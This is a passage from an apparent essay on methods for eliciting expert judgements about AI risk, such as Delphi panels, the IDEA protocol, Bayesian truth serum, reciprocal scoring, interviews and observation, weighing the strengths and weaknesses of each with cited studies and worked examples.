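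The method also takes time. Each person has to give 30 numbers to answer ten test questions, which is a lot to add to a 16-minute survey. The method therefore suits a panel of ten or twenty people better than a survey of thousands.

### Answering again after seeing other people's reasons

Unlike a one-off survey, the Delphi method lets experts correct misunderstandings and learn from colleagues who have noticed something they missed. Experts answer anonymously, the organisers send everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts answer again. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces these principles to work by Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer in 1963. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, or to change one's mind without embarrassment.

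The Delphi method has an encouraging record outside AI. In a 1999 review of experiments, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple combination of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. They found no consistent advantage for Delphi over other structured group methods.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. For each of 24 risks, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A loss of more than a million lives or $100 billion counted as catastrophic. In later rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous comments.

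The panel estimated that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations carried on as usual. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With practical safety measures, the estimates for five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%.

That last result looks suspicious, because the list includes risks as different as weapons and false information. It would be surprising if every one of them had more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 despite safety measures. People who have to divide 100 points among five boxes may put a few in each, which would create a minimum that has little to do with any particular risk. Three rounds of feedback can't correct this if all the experts do it.

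The panel was also subject to selection effects. Some experts nominated themselves, and panelists rated only the risks they knew well, which may be the ones that worry them most. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They add that experts still disagreed sharply about the chance of the worst outcomes, and that Delphi "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements. A single average hides this useful information about where experts disagree.

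### Discussion in the IDEA protocol

Some AI researchers prefer a variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Experts first study the material and answer alone, then discuss the question with a moderator, then answer again in private. The organisers average the final answers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) stresses that experts don't have to agree or even change their first estimates. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence.

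In IDEA, experts also give four numbers for each estimate: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. Its designers think this reduces overconfidence. ESPAI's question about catastrophe collects only a best guess, so someone who is sure the figure is 5% can give the same answer as someone who has no idea.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos et al., 2025) tried the protocol on a question about cybercrime. Starting from 25% without AI, experts estimated the chance that a criminal group could create working malware with an AI model's help. They made an estimate for each of five increasingly hard hacking puzzles, assuming each time that the puzzle was the hardest the model could solve. For each puzzle, they had seven and a half minutes to answer, five to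 discuss and two and a half to revise.

Discussion quickly corrected an apparent misunderstanding on the easiest puzzle, where one expert changed their answer from 75% to 30%. Everyone else had first answered between 25% and 35%. But the experts worked in two separate groups, and on the fourth puzzle the groups' answers moved further apart.

| Estimates for the fourth puzzle | Before discussion | After discussion |
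|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |

The gap between the group averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points, while the experts within each group moved closer to agreement. Group A had decided that a model able to solve such puzzles would greatly help low-skilled criminals. Group B had decided that solving them is weak evidence that a model can do the messier work of building malware. Both arguments are reasonable, and an expert's group may have partly determined which one they accepted.

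Five experts are too few to prove much, but the result shows a drawback of discussion. A persuasive colleague can lead a whole group into the same error, which averaging can't remove. Running two groups revealed the disagreement, whereas if all five experts had been in one group, they might have agreed on either answer and looked far more certain than they were. Murray and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which discussion improved the accuracy of IDEA estimates, but nobody has yet checked the malware estimates against real attacks.

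IDEA also demands a lot of experts' time and effort. Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts to a two-hour workshop. Seven answered every question, and two of those seven had misread what they were asked. A fuller study demands much more of both. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports that one ransomware scenario required each expert to give 50 sets of estimates and reasons, over weeks or months.

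This expense is one reason researchers are trying language models in place of human panels. *Scalable Delphi* cites a 2024 study in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with people's but had a positive bias. Even an accurate panel of models wouldn't show what AI researchers believe, which is what ESPAI measures.

### Rewarding answers that nobody can check

Paying forecasters for accuracy encourages careful thought, but no one could collect payment for correctly predicting human extinction. Two methods avoid this problem by scoring each answer against other people's answers.

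Drazen Prelec, a professor at MIT, introduced the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Respondents choose an answer and also predict what percentage of people will choose each one. An answer then earns:

> score = ln(share who gave the answer / share that people predicted)

Suppose 40% of researchers say the chance of an AI catastrophe is above 10%, but respondents predicted on average that only 25% would say so. Each "yes" then scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and each "no" scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. The full version of this scoring method also rewards accurate predictions.

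This method rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as weak evidence of what others think. Someone who privately sees a high risk will usually expect that view to be more common than others realise, and so expect an honest answer to earn the highest reward.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested whether this scoring method makes people answer more truthfully. Participants completed questionnaires on whether they recognised brand names and scientific terms, a third of which did not exist. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented items, and participants whose pay depended on their score answered more truthfully.

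An AI survey could use the truth serum to find out whether researchers hide their real views, for example because they fear looking alarmist. But ESPAI is anonymous, and its respondents have little reason to lie. They are more likely to be sincere but badly informed, which the method can't fix.

Prelec and two colleagues later used the same two questions to identify correct answers. Many people wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg also tend to know that most people will get it wrong, so the correct answer is more popular than predicted. According to MIT News, choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer produced 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting on subjects such as state capitals, skin diagnoses and art prices.

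This method could help with AI questions on which a minority has inside knowledge. For example, laboratory staff who have seen an unreleased model may know what it can do and also know that most conference authors would guess wrong. The method is unlikely to help predict the date of HLMI, because there may be no informed minority on that question.

### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Reciprocal scoring was designed for forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide people with good track records into two independent groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If everybody expects the other group to research the question carefully, each person's best strategy is to do the same.

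The team tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers later became known. People scored this way were about as accurate as people scored on ordinary accuracy, and both groups did better than a control group with neither incentive. In a second study, superforecasters estimated how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. Ordinary scoring was impossible because nobody can directly observe how many people would have died under a different policy.

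But the method rewards forecasters for agreeing, which leads to accurate answers only under favourable conditions. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. A quick search suggests 100 million, while careful research would lead to 500 million. The three can win by all answering 500 million, but also by all answering 100 million, or even zero. The team's remedy is to make sure everyone knows that at least one forecaster will do the research.

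That remedy depends on careful people reaching the same answer. In XPT, AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed after months of debate. An AI expert who put the chance of extinction at 3%, the tournament's expert median, but had to predict the superforecasters' median would have earned the most by writing 0.38%. Recruiting both groups from the same kind of forecaster would remove this conflict, but then neither group could correct a mistake they both made.

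Reciprocal scoring handles private knowledge worst. A forecaster who has read an obscure article should ignore it if the other group won't know about it. Karger and colleagues answer that large groups will usually find the same information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This works for published articles but not for a confidential result or a hunch that a method is about to fail. Reciprocal scoring rewards people for leaving out such knowledge, which might be what makes practitioners worth asking.

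Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend using reciprocal scoring to supplement ordinary accuracy scores, including for long-range scenarios. This supplementary role is sensible because the scores can motivate effort, but close agreement between the groups of forecasters isn't evidence that their forecast is right. The method also makes questions harder to understand, as LEAP's organisers found when they reported a predicted share of votes as a probability.

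### Listening to people answer

Think-aloud tests are the cheapest way to find out what respondents believe a question means. A few people say what they are thinking as they answer a draft, and the researcher listens for misreadings. AI Impacts tested ESPAI's questions this way. Saeri and colleagues tested their own questions with six experts and discovered that the $10 billion threshold for a financial catastrophe was too low, because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. They raised it to $100 billion, which left the scale with no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

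Six testers are likely to catch common misunderstandings but not rare ones. If one respondent in five misreads a question, the chance that at least one of six testers does is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. If one in twenty misreads it, the chance is 26%. People may also answer more carefully when somebody is listening. Testing did not remove the large gap between ESPAI's HLMI and FAOL forecasts, perhaps because each tester, like each respondent, had no reason to compare the two questions.

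A session takes about an hour, and a team can finish the whole exercise in a week. This method offers the most benefit for the effort of any discussed here, but it improves the question without adding to the respondent's knowledge.

### Interviews about past decisions

Experts who can't explain how they make judgements in general can often say what they noticed on a particular occasion. Gary Klein and his colleagues based the critical decision method on this in the 1980s. The interviewer asks for one difficult case from the expert's own experience and goes through it several times. The expert first tells the story, then helps put the events on a timeline. The interviewer next asks what the expert saw at each turning point, what they expected and what else they considered. Finally, the interviewer asks what would have happened if some detail had been different, and what a beginner would have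 missed. Researchers used this method to identify the signs of infection that neonatal nurses had been relying on.

An interviewer could ask an AI researcher about a project they abandoned just before it would have failed, or one they continued when colleagues had given up. The answers might reveal warning signs in early results that nobody has written down. Other researchers could then test whether those signs predict which new projects succeed. However, people who know how a project ended tend to remember having seen it coming, which makes their accounts less reliable. Each interview takes a skilled interviewer around two hours, and the analysis takes much longer. The method also needs a past case to discuss, so it can't bring out knowledge about HLMI.

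Experts can discuss the future in longer, more open interviews. In 2024 Epoch AI interviewed a small group of AI researchers about how AI might automate their own work. They generally expected coding and debugging to be automated first but disagreed about how far automation would go. They also described how they divided up their work and which parts they thought would hold progress back. These details, which a survey asking only for dates would miss, let a reader see whether two people disagree about AI or about what research involves.

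Long interviews with experts are a good source of questions for a survey, including ones its designers would not have thought of. They can't show how common a view is, because a handful of people who agree to talk for an hour or more aren't a representative sample. A friendly interviewer can also encourage people to sound more certain than they are.

### Watching researchers work

Observing experts at work avoids relying on what they say about themselves. *Laboratory Life* (Latour and Woolgar, 1979) draws on about two years that the sociologist Bruno Latour spent in a California biology laboratory, watching how scientists argued over results and decided which ones to believe. An observer in an AI laboratory could record which experiments researchers choose, how soon they give up on them and whose doubts the others take seriously. Comparing these choices with the results would show whether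 researchers can tell what will work, even if they can't explain how.

Observing a team at work is by far the hardest of these methods to carry out. The observer needs months of time, permission from a company that guards its secrets, and enough technical knowledge to follow the work. The findings describe only one team, which may behave differently while being watched. They also go out of date quickly because the field's tools change every few months.

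AI companies could do some of this themselves at much lower cost, because they already keep records of their experiments. Sarma and colleagues recommend that the leading laboratories track in a standard way how much of their research AI has automated, and say that outsiders' estimates based on indirect signs would be far less reliable. If researchers also recorded what they expected before each experiment, the same records would provide thousands of scored forecasts. Individual companies may hesitate to share such figures because they could help competitors or attract regulators, so Sarma and colleagues suggest that the companies agree on common rules or that governments help arrange the exchange.
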